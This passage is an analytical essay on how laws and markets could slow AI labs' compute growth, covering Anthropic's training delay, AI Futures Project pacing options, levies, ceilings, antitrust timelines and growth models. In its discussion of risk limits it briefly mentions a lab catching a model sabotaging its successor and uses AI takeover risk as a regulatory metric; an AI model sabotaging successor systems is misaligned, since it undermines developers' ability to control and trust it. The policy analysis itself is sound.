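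A six-week delay does almost nothing to slow the growth of compute, though Amodei called it "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the company will have about 11% more in January than it had six weeks earlier, so it could start a larger training run than the one it postponed. In the meantime, it can use the chips to serve customers or improve existing models.

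One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and been due to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so flagrant that someone inside the company would expose it. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was real, but embedded evaluators could, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

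Investors did not seem worried. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may also have moved them.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy steps like these, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this can work but thinks the downsides are too great. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and its racing encourages others to race. The safety standards they copy may also be far too low. A delay is harder to copy than a testing method, since a rival that waits six weeks gives up some of its own lead.

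### Four ways to pace American labs

A week after the staff letter, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed options for a domestic law. It describes them as tentative and would introduce them roughly from easiest to hardest.

The government could first order a temporary pause on improving frontier models. It could enforce the pause simply by requiring labs to use all their working compute to serve outside customers. Labs might generate training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, but no lab could train a new frontier model.

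The second option would let some research resume. A lab would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it published, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

The government could instead limit which models a lab may use to automate its research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It recommends adopting either this rule or the compute shares, not both.

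The last option is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the danger that each lab's work posed over the coming period, and the lab would have to stay below a legal maximum. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example limit for the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If three labs each ran this risk, the combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high compared with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the same example, though, the assessors put the risk of going at full speed at 75%.

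In theory a risk limit is the best of the four, because a lab could move faster by making its work safer. Under a risk limit, a lab that caught a model sabotaging its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a fixed share of compute would only slow the lab down. But nobody knows how to estimate such risks well, so the estimates would be much easier to dispute than a count of chips. Labs would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked.

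### Reserving compute for outside customers

The compute-share rule is the clearest example of how a law can slow research without slowing reinvestment. The lab in Amodei's toy model spends $100 billion a year on compute. The table applies the 70% and 25% minimums to that lab and assumes the lab can sell the extra capacity at the same price.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for customers | $50 billion | $70 billion |
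| Compute for published safety research | No minimum | $25 billion |
| Compute for other research | Up to $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Revenue | $150 billion | $210 billion |
| Revenue minus compute costs | $50 billion | $110 billion |

If some of the published safety work also helps make models more capable, the lab loses at least four-fifths of the compute it could have spent on that goal. The AI Futures Project assumes this benefit equals another 5% of compute. Yet the lab has more than twice as much money left over, and the rule doesn't stop it from spending that money on chips.

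The real gain would probably be smaller, because prices would fall if every lab moved compute from research to customers at once. But the lab in the example would be using 40% more compute to serve customers, so its revenue would drop only if the price fell by more than 29%. Its models would also improve more slowly, which might reduce demand in later years, though customers could not switch to an American rival whose models were improving faster.

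The rule also limits research to a share of the lab's compute, not a fixed amount, so the compute allowed for research increases as the lab grows. Once the lab's total compute reached $1 trillion a year, the permitted 5% would be $50 billion, as much as all its research used before the rule. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the lab would reach $1 trillion in about two and a half years. AI Futures Project would have the government measure the labs' capabilities and adjust the minimums, so officials could respond by raising the customers' share, but they would have to keep raising it.

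The rule would restrict purchases if customer demand were low. Suppose customers wanted only $50 billion of compute. If the government counted only chips in use, the lab could run about $71 billion in total, since $50 billion is 70% of that. The other $29 billion would sit idle, so the lab would have little reason to order more. It would be more likely to cut its prices until all the chips were in use.

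A lab with twice as many customers could do twice as much research. The leader would keep its advantage over smaller labs, and a newcomer without customers could do almost no research. This is one reason critics say pacing protects incumbents.

A lab might try to disguise research as customer service by paying an outside company to run the lab's models, generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data from outsiders and from training on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive access would check that outside customers were real.

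The requirement to publish safety research addresses another evasion, in which a lab labels capabilities research as safety work. Almost any experiment can be given that label, and a regulator would struggle to judge which ones deserve it. If the lab has to publish its results and most of its code, it pays for the experiment while its competitors share the benefit, so it has little reason to mislabel capabilities research. But it may also avoid testing its best methods on safety problems for fear of revealing them. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the exceptions for trade secrets seemed to work.

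### How long one country can slow down

The AI Futures Project estimates that America currently leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped entirely, because much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs and methods of American models. A domestic slowdown could therefore last perhaps a year before the US government had to choose between ending it and losing the lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead during that time by restricting chip exports to China.

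A year of slowdown would be worth most if it came late, when the models were most dangerous and could also help most with safety research. All members of the group would begin strict pacing when AI can fully automate software engineering, but in July they disagreed about whether to start immediately. Their median forecasts for that milestone then ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group shortened its forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November. Waiting for the milestone also risks letting labs pass it before everyone agrees it has arrived.

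An agreement with China could provide years or even decades of extra time, but inspectors would have to detect cheating by governments as well as companies, probably with monitoring devices in data centres. So far the US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps. Amodei welcomed a planned hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but would not limit the compute that either country's labs can buy.

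## The case against limiting reinvestment

The Trump administration and much of the AI industry oppose limits on how fast a lab can grow. They expect limits to deprive people of useful technology and let China take the lead, and they suspect that the labs asking for rules want protection from competitors. Another objection is that limits are unnecessary because expensive chips, slow construction and cautious lenders already constrain how much compute a company can add.

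### What people would lose

President Trump promised in September 2026 not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, Basu reported. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he also said communities had no reason to oppose data centres unless they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor".

Sales give a rough idea of what customers could lose under a ceiling on reinvestment. Anthropic's customers pay it about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so its services must be worth at least that much to them. If a ceiling stopped those sales from doubling, customers would go without services they value at another $68 billion or more a year. The loss to society would be smaller, because the chips, electricity and engineers could do other work, and another lab might serve some of the customers.

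The largest benefits people hope for from AI, such as cures for cancer, have not arrived. Amodei conceded in August that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A one-year slowdown would probably delay those benefits by up to a year, and some people who are ill now could die as a result. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much safer the extra year would make AI.

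### The lead over China

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 aimed to give American companies largely free rein so that they would outpace Chinese rivals, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until that month, later attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval, and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". In 2025, OpenAI had told the government that the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed how quickly the gap with China was narrowing, according to Just Security.

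This argument assumes that Chinese labs can get enough chips to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by only 1–2%. A 2% loss would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times.

A strict limit on all American labs would reduce America's compute lead over China much more. If American compute doubled each year while China's grew 2.5-fold, the tenfold lead would shrink to about fivefold in three years and disappear in ten. If American compute stopped growing, the lead would disappear in two and a half years.

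But China might not be able to grow that fast with its own chips. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic expects the total computing capacity of Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, to equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view as well as a security one, because it would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

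Chinese labs also keep up by smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres and copying American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Copying helps explain why, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, America has a tenfold lead in compute but a lead of only four to eight months in models. America's lead is therefore less safe than the compute figures suggest, though slower American progress would also give Chinese labs less to copy.

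Export policy matters even more if a limit frees up chips. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at an Axios event that he measures success against China by the market share of American chips and models (Axios, 2025). By that measure, every Nvidia chip sold abroad is a gain. But if export rules let Chinese labs buy the chips that American labs had to give up, the limit would speed up Chinese labs as well as slow down American ones. If the limit applied only to the leading lab, other American labs could buy most of those chips, and the country's lead would hardly change.

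Sacks may also be wrong that China would accept no constraints. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content. But those rules don't slow the growth of compute, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a limit that slowed it.

### Whether limits protect the leader

Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", saying it uses fear of AI to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily follow. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner likewise argues that large companies learn to use regulation to "build a moat" around their position. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the same outlet, argues that Anthropic can't risk letting AI become a more open market unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

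Doctorow (2026), a critic of large technology companies, argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that AI companies lose money on every customer and that a moratorium would rescue them by eliminating competition. Anthropic's recent accounts don't fit the claim about losses well, but Amodei's toy model supports the claim about a moratorium. The lab in that model makes a profit of $50 billion a year after spending $50 billion on training. If a law stopped every lab from training and the lab kept its customers, its profit would double to $100 billion.

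In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere and favours regulation, but thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf would rather have the government write and enforce the rules.

Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. Amodei also accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much compute.

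California and New York have exemptions based on a $500 million revenue threshold, but these help less once a growing lab has just passed it. A hypothetical compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 10% of that lab's revenue, compared with 0.07% of Anthropic's.

Whether a limit protects the leader depends on what it restricts:

| Rule | Effect on the leader | Effect on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
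| Ceiling of 10 gigawatts for each company | Stops growing at the ceiling | None, and chips may become cheaper |
| Compute tax with a rate that rises with use | Pays the highest rate | Pays little |
| Fixed compliance cost for every developer | Hardly notices it | May lose much of its revenue |
| Six-month wait for approval of each model | Sells its older models meanwhile | Has nothing to sell |
| Halt to all training of new models | Keeps its customers and its lead | Can't catch up |

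Sacks's criticism is strong against the last three rules but weak against the first two. Even a fixed compliance cost would rarely keep a newcomer from the frontier, because one gigawatt of data centres costs $38 billion. It would matter more to small companies that adapt existing models or publish open ones, but exemptions can protect them.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also suggested that the companies agree not to build superintelligence. Without an antitrust exemption, such an agreement could expose them to claims like those in the *Buist* lawsuit.

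### Restraints that already exist

Constantin reports that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs. AEI, a conservative think tank, has published a similar argument that lawsuits would reveal which uses of AI cause harm and would be less likely than government licences to protect established companies. The European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

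Liability gives a lab a reason to make safer products, and a large judgment against it would leave it with less money for compute. But liability doesn't slow the growth of a lab whose products injure nobody. Prices, construction times and investors restrain growth more directly.

### How a large buyer raises its own costs

A small company can buy chips without affecting their price, but a very large order can push the price up. Suppose a lab plans to buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, for $3 billion. To get another 10,000, it must outbid other customers, which raises the price to $31,500. If it pays that price for the whole order, the total rises to $3.465 billion. The extra chips therefore add $465 million to the bill, or $46,500 each, while a startup that buys a hundred chips pays $31,500 for each.

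The same thing can happen with electricity. A small data centre may be able to use spare capacity on the grid, but a lab that wants several gigawatts at one site may have to pay for a new power station.

Large customers often get discounts on compute, as the FTC found in the cloud partnerships. A leading AI company can therefore push up the market price and still pay less than a startup does.

The growth model shows how higher chip prices affect a leader and a rival. Suppose the leader earns $1.00 a year from each dollar of hardware and the rival earns $0.60, with all else as in the earlier example. If chip prices are multiplied by p, the growth rate becomes g = s·m·r/p − d.

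| Chip price | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate | Time for the leader's lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.45 | 0.17 | 2.5 years |
| 30% higher | 0.29 | 0.07 | 3.2 years |
| 68% higher | 0.17 | 0 | 4.2 years |

Higher chip prices slow the leader's growth and the rate at which it pulls away from its rival, but the rival stops growing first. If the rival then went out of business, the leader would face less competition for both chips and customers.

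### Longer waits for each expansion

Large expansions also take longer, according to Epoch AI's estimates based on figures from mid-2025. A lab can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. An investment of $10–30 billion takes two to three years because it requires a very large data centre and perhaps a power station. At around $300 billion, chip makers would need to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

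Investors prefer to expand compute in stages and see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which slows growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

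The estimate is uncertain, and Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the more usual one to two years. A company can also apply for permits before it has the money to build.

Worldwide figures fit the prediction of a slowdown better than the leading labs' figures do. Growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed since 2023, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster than the 2.2-fold rate that Epoch AI expected to slow. These labs order compute years ahead, before they know what the previous expansion will earn. The lenders behind Anthropic's deal with Apollo pay in stages, but as the hardware arrives rather than as it makes a profit.

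Long-term orders also help the richest buyer get ahead of its rivals. When factories are full, a lab that has reserved their output keeps growing while a rival without reservations waits for new capacity.

### When investors pull back

Outside money has paid for much of the labs' growth, so investors could slow that growth sharply by withdrawing. In the worked case, losing that money would cut the growth rate from 0.75 to 0.45.

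The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives some reason to expect this. It describes repeated swings since July in what investors expect AI companies to earn. It also calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. AI companies' heavy demand for capital may also be helping to push up interest rates around the world, which would make their own borrowing more expensive.

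The sums are large enough to make lenders cautious. The Bank of England expects the biggest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts those companies' total exposure, including leases and promises to buy equipment, at just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

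The Bank warned that investors could pull back, but they had not abandoned the leading labs. Anthropic sold about $94 billion of shares six days before the report came out. OpenAI may have met more resistance. Basu reported that in late September it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and by November the valuation was $1.25 trillion.

A financial crisis would probably first hurt weaker companies such as CoreWeave, which already pays far more than Anthropic to borrow. If lenders stopped funding the whole industry, Anthropic would grow more slowly, but it could use the cash from its listing to take over capacity that failing rivals had ordered. Its share of the world's compute might rise even if its total compute grew less than planned. Investors also respond to expected profits, so they are least likely to slow a lab whose models are both dangerous and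 very profitable.

### How to tell which account is right

If markets restrain the leading lab, its share of new chips should level off even while demand for its services exceeds supply, and it should pay more for each additional chip than its rivals do. If markets mainly hold back everyone else, the leader's share should rise during shortages and periods of tight credit. Spending alone can't show which is happening, because a lab spends more when prices rise even if it gets no more chips.

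If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew as in Epoch AI's illustration, their combined share of the world's total would rise from 15–20% at the end of 2025 to 20–27% a year later. If their share stayed flat despite strong demand, that would be good evidence that markets were restraining them.

However, recent figures suggest that Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the global supply. Even if Anthropic paid 30% more for all its compute, in line with the rise in chip rental prices by May 2026, its fourfold growth in spending would mean about 3.1 times as much compute each year. The computing power of chips sold worldwide grew only about 2.5-fold.

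## How quickly each limit acts compared with how quickly a leader grows

The limits are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical company. It starts with 100 units of compute, each worth $1 billion, and has the same earnings and costs as the company in the growth model's worked case. For now, it has no outside funding and chip prices stay constant. Its compute therefore grows at a continuous rate of 0.45 a year and reaches about 950 units in five years.

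| Limit | Effect on the loop | Growth rate | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.45 | 950 |
| Reporting threshold | Adds duties, takes no money | 0.45 | 950 |
| Cap on investors' returns | Keeps cash in the company | 0.45 | 950 |
| Levy on profit after hardware is deducted | Leaves no profit to tax | 0.45 | 950 |
| Windfall clause, illustrative schedule | Takes under 1% of the surplus | 0.45 | 950 |
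| 90-day wait before a model helps build the next | Doesn't restrict sales | 0.45 | 950 |
| Compute tax of 10% | Makes hardware dearer | 0.39 | 690 |
| Levy of 20% on cash before reinvestment | Takes a fifth of the surplus | 0.31 | 470 |
| Licensing delays that cut revenue by a fifth | Lowers the surplus by a fifth | 0.31 | 470 |
| Supplier's 20% share of revenue | Lowers the surplus by two-sevenths | 0.25 | 350 |
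| Ceiling of 300 units | Stops growth after 2.4 years | 0.45, then 0 | 300 |
| Ban on adding data-centre capacity | Allows only replacements | 0 | 100 |

Five of the eleven limits leave the leader at about 950 units. They may still inform regulators, slow research or raise money for the public, but they take little or none of the money the company would have spent on chips.

The 20% levy on cash works slowly. After one year the leader has only 13% less compute than it would have without the levy, and after five years it has 50% less. It still reaches 950 units, but a little over two years later than it otherwise would.

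The ceiling has no effect for about 2.4 years and then stops growth completely. For the first three and a half years, a company paying the levy has less compute than a company under the ceiling, so someone who thinks the next three years are the dangerous ones might prefer the levy. The company under the ceiling also builds up money that it can't spend on expansion, about $345 billion by the end of the fifth year, which is more than its hardware is worth.

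The levy has this effect only if it applies to the company's cash before any spending on compute, whether bought or rented. EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), a common measure, deducts the cost of renting hardware but not of buying it. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" projection from December 2025 in which Anthropic had an EBITDA loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue that year, so a levy on EBITDA would have taken nothing from the company.

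### Total compute against share of the world's compute

Suppose the rest of the world starts with 400 units and grows at 0.25 a year. The leader then has 20% of the total, somewhat more than the 10–15% that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Other companies' hardware also loses 25% of its value each year, so a growth rate of 0.25 means that they reinvest 50% of their stock. After five years:

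| Case | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 949 | 1,396 | 40% |
| Only the leader pays the 20% levy | 471 | 1,396 | 25% |
| Everyone pays the levy | 471 | 847 | 36% |
| Only the leader pays, and others buy the chips it gives up | 471 | 1,874 | 20% |
| Ceiling of 300 for each company, which only the leader reaches | 300 | 1,396 | 18% |

A levy that everyone pays leaves the world with 44% less compute but lowers the leader's share by less than five percentage points. A levy on the leader alone cuts the world's compute by only 20% and the leader's share by 15 points. The uniform levy therefore suits people who worry more about total compute than about the leader's share.

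The leader's share depends on the gap between its growth rate and everyone else's. Without a levy, the gap is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The uniform levy lowers the leader's growth rate by 0.14 and the others' by 0.10, because the leader earns more from each unit and so pays more per unit. The gap narrows to 0.16, so the leader's share still rises. A uniform levy of 50% would halve the gap to 0.10 but also stop everyone except the leader from growing. A levy of about 29% on the leader alone would hold its share at 20%.

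A uniform ceiling reduces the leader's share much more than a uniform levy does, because it affects only companies that have grown to 300 units. The rest of the world has 1,396 units, which would have to be divided among at least five companies for none of them to reach the ceiling too.

These results still roughly hold at more realistic growth rates. If a leader's compute quadruples each year while everyone else's triples, both grow far faster than in the example, but the gap between their continuous growth rates is 0.29, not very different from the example's 0.20.

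The gap can also widen when companies are equally well run. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest one pulls away even when all of them follow the same rule. The essay is about countries, but the same arithmetic applies to companies. Accelerating growth of this kind would make a uniform levy even less effective at protecting rivals. But rivals benefit from being able to copy the leader's methods without paying to discover them. Forethought considers such copying the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow all the others.

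### Legal delay against doubling time

Some limits take effect only after a government wins in court. The U.S. case against Google over internet search is a useful guide to how long that takes, partly because the government accused Google of running a similar loop. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) says Google used its monopoly profits to buy preferential treatment for its search engine, creating a "self-reinforcing cycle of monopolization".

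The Justice Department sued Google on 20 October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies almost 59 months later, on 2 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The two trials took up about 12 weeks of that time, with nine weeks in late 2023 on whether Google had broken the law and 15 days in May 2025 on remedies.

The case is still on appeal. The court entered its final judgment on 5 December 2025, and PPC Land reports that Google appealed the following month. The government appealed in February 2026 because it wanted stronger remedies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). PYMNTS's *Justice Department to Appeal Ruling in Google Search Antitrust Case* reports that the appeals court generally decides about a year after it receives notice of an appeal. A decision would then come in early 2027, about 75 months after the government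 sued.

The table shows how many times larger a company's compute would become over the same periods.

| Doubling time | When the first trial opened (35 months) | Remedies ruling (almost 59 months) | Likely appeal decision (75 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 32 times | 325 times | 1,700 times |
| 9 months | 15 times | 90 times | 320 times |
| 18 months | 4 times | 9.5 times | 18 times |

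The nine-month figure is Epoch AI's worldwide doubling time for new chips, and applying it to one company's stock of compute is an assumption. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total stock has been doubling faster, every seven months since 2022. The 18-month figure is close to the worked case.

Five more years of growth at any of the faster rates may be unrealistic. Epoch AI calculates that once the largest labs use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. In another analysis, Epoch AI describes a natural expectation that the labs' revenue growth will slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to 20–30%. If a lab's compute grew for one year at each of the first three rates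 and then at 25% a year, it would still be about 14 times larger when the remedies ruling arrived.

The delay also makes it hard to design a suitable remedy. The government sued Google two years before ChatGPT came out, but the ruling had to cover AI products as well as search. A remedy aimed at an AI lab's supply contracts might likewise come after the lab had changed suppliers. But companies sometimes change their behaviour while a case is pending, so a lawsuit can have some effect before the ruling.

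Forethought's essay ends with a much more extreme case, in which a single company outgrows the rest of the world. The company first gains a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's compute, and fights off competition lawsuits. It then acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. If this capital doubled every month for nine months, it would be worth $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. The essay says growth probably won't be that fast, and predicts a doubling time of roughly a year soon after AGI. If growth were that fast, a case on the Google timetable would still be more than two years from trial after the nine months.

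### Changing the assumptions

The first table assumes that the company funds itself, keeps 70% of its revenue after running costs and faces the limit from the first day. The next table relaxes these assumptions and no longer assumes that revenue rises exactly in line with compute.

| Assumption | No limit, after five years | 20% cash levy, after five years | When compute reaches the 300-unit ceiling |
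|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 949 | 471 | 2.4 years |
| Outside money worth 30% of its compute each year | 4,250 | 2,110 | 1.5 years |
| Keeps 50% of revenue after running costs | 349 | 212 | 4.4 years |
| Revenue rises 0.8% for each 1% more compute | 534 | 336 | 2.9 years |
| Revenue rises 1.2% for each 1% more compute | 3,585 | 877 | 2.1 years |
| Limit starts three years late | 949 | 717 | Already at 386 when the limit starts |

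Outside finance makes the biggest difference to how the limits compare. In that row the levy still halves the leader's compute, but only if investors put in no more than they would have without it. For every 100 units of compute the company has, the levy takes 14 of the 70 that the company would have reinvested each year, so investors could cancel it completely by raising their yearly contribution from 30% to 44% of the company's compute.

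Anthropic's finances suggest that borrowing might offset the levy. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme, the levy would have cost it at most about $1.3 billion a year at the worked case's margin, and lenders later supplied nearly all of that $50 billion. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the loans for Anthropic's chips as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for several labs by the end of 2028. A 10% compute tax is harder to offset by borrowing, because it also applies to compute bought with borrowed money. It would lower the leader's five-year total from 4,250 units to about 2,700.

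Outside finance also changes the result for a cap on investors' returns. If the cap halved the amount investors put in, the growth rate would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 and the leader would have about 2,010 units after five years, slightly fewer than under the levy.

A ceiling matters less when margins are lower, because the leader grows more slowly. The earlier rough estimate from Anthropic's revenue put self-funded growth at between 0.06 and 0.22 a year. Even at the top of that range, the leader would need about five years to reach 300 units. A ceiling three times the leader's current size would probably not bind such a lab for years unless the lab also had outside money, as Anthropic does.

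Starting the levy three years late lets the leader keep about half of what the levy would have taken. A late 300-unit ceiling is more awkward, because the leader already has 386 units and the government must either make it give up 86 or let it keep them. If the leader's compute doubled every nine months, it would pass 300 units after 14 months and reach 1,600 after three years. The government would then probably find it very hard to enforce the 300-unit ceiling.

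The levy on profit after deducting hardware, the reporting threshold and the wait between models all leave growth unchanged in every row. The ceiling stops growth at 300 units in every row where it starts on time. These conclusions are therefore much more reliable than any of the figures for the levy, which range from 212 to 2,110 units.

### What published growth models assume

Economists have built more elaborate models of AI growth, and they disagree about where new compute comes from. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present the model closest to the loop described here in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In one version, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data. They note that output can mean the revenue of a single AI company.

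They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose 1% more training compute makes a model 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability brings in 2% more revenue. The product of the two elasticities is 1, so revenue rises by the same percentage as compute and growth continues at a steady rate. Growth speeds up without outside help if the product is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The growth formula used here assumes a product of exactly 1, and the rows for 0.8% and 1.2% in the last table show the results for products below and above that.

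Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment rises 1% when output rises 1%. That remains true if a levy always takes a fifth, so the levy slows the loop but can't turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. A ceiling stops that particular loop because it breaks the link between revenue and compute.

The paper's numerical estimates cover the loop in which AI improves its own software. They leave out the economic loops, partly because the larger ones are slower. For the software loop to sustain its own acceleration, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, and rising. These estimates are not direct evidence of how strongly revenue feeds back into compute.

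*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of loop in a simulation of a whole economy. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. That is slightly less time than the Google case will have taken if the appeals court rules in early 2027.

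Limits on hardware matter less in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which treats compute as roughly constant. AI systems do the research, and the software's efficiency A grows as

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Here C is the compute devoted to AI research and δ is a constant. As in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, β stands for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but λ now measures how much extra AI labour helps. If λ is larger than β, growth becomes explosive even though C never changes. A ceiling lowers C but doesn't change the exponent on A, so it can delay the explosion but can't prevent it. With λ = 0.5, halving the compute would make the time until the explosion 41% longer.

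Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment within the model and makes rapid expansion more expensive. A levy in such a model would change how much people wanted to invest, whereas the simple formula keeps the reinvested share fixed. Even with the added expense of rapid expansion, Epoch AI says the model projects "truly vast amounts of AI investment". Another version adds investor uncertainty and obstacles to moving workers between jobs, so users can check how much the results depend on markets adjusting smoothly.

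*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so the lab loses little by waiting. A lab that normally uses half its compute to make models more capable can stop that work for a year, after which it has four times as much compute. It can then do the postponed research with only an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety. In Gan's main scenario, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, provided safety research is productive enough for the lab to meet the plan's commitments on risk and delay.

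The plan also leaves customers with no service for the first two years. In Gan's model, the lab's compute would still grow 16-fold during that time. But a lab that relied on its own revenue to buy chips would have nothing to reinvest, and its hardware would lose 39% of its value at the depreciation rate used here. Unless the lab had already saved enough, investors would have to pay for the growth while it had no sales.

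## Whether a leader could avoid, break or renegotiate a limit

The calculations so far assume that the leader obeys the limit. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could instead move its computing abroad, hide some of it, break the rule and accept the penalty, or get the rule changed. Its chances of success depend mostly on who controls the next chips it needs and who can refuse its requests.

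### Building abroad

If the United States set a ceiling that counted only data centres on American soil, a lab could keep growing in the Persian Gulf, where governments have money, energy and a wish to host AI. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $190 billion. OpenAI was expected to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so a lab of that size could nearly double its compute by taking over the campus.

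Moving takes time, though. The campus's first cluster is the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus, should be running by the end of the year, more than a year after the announcement.

A ceiling would miss Stargate UAE unless it also counted foreign compute that a lab uses but doesn't own.

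### How far American export law reaches

A lab can't escape American export controls by shipping chips straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, because the controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept this worldwide reach in November 2026, when it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

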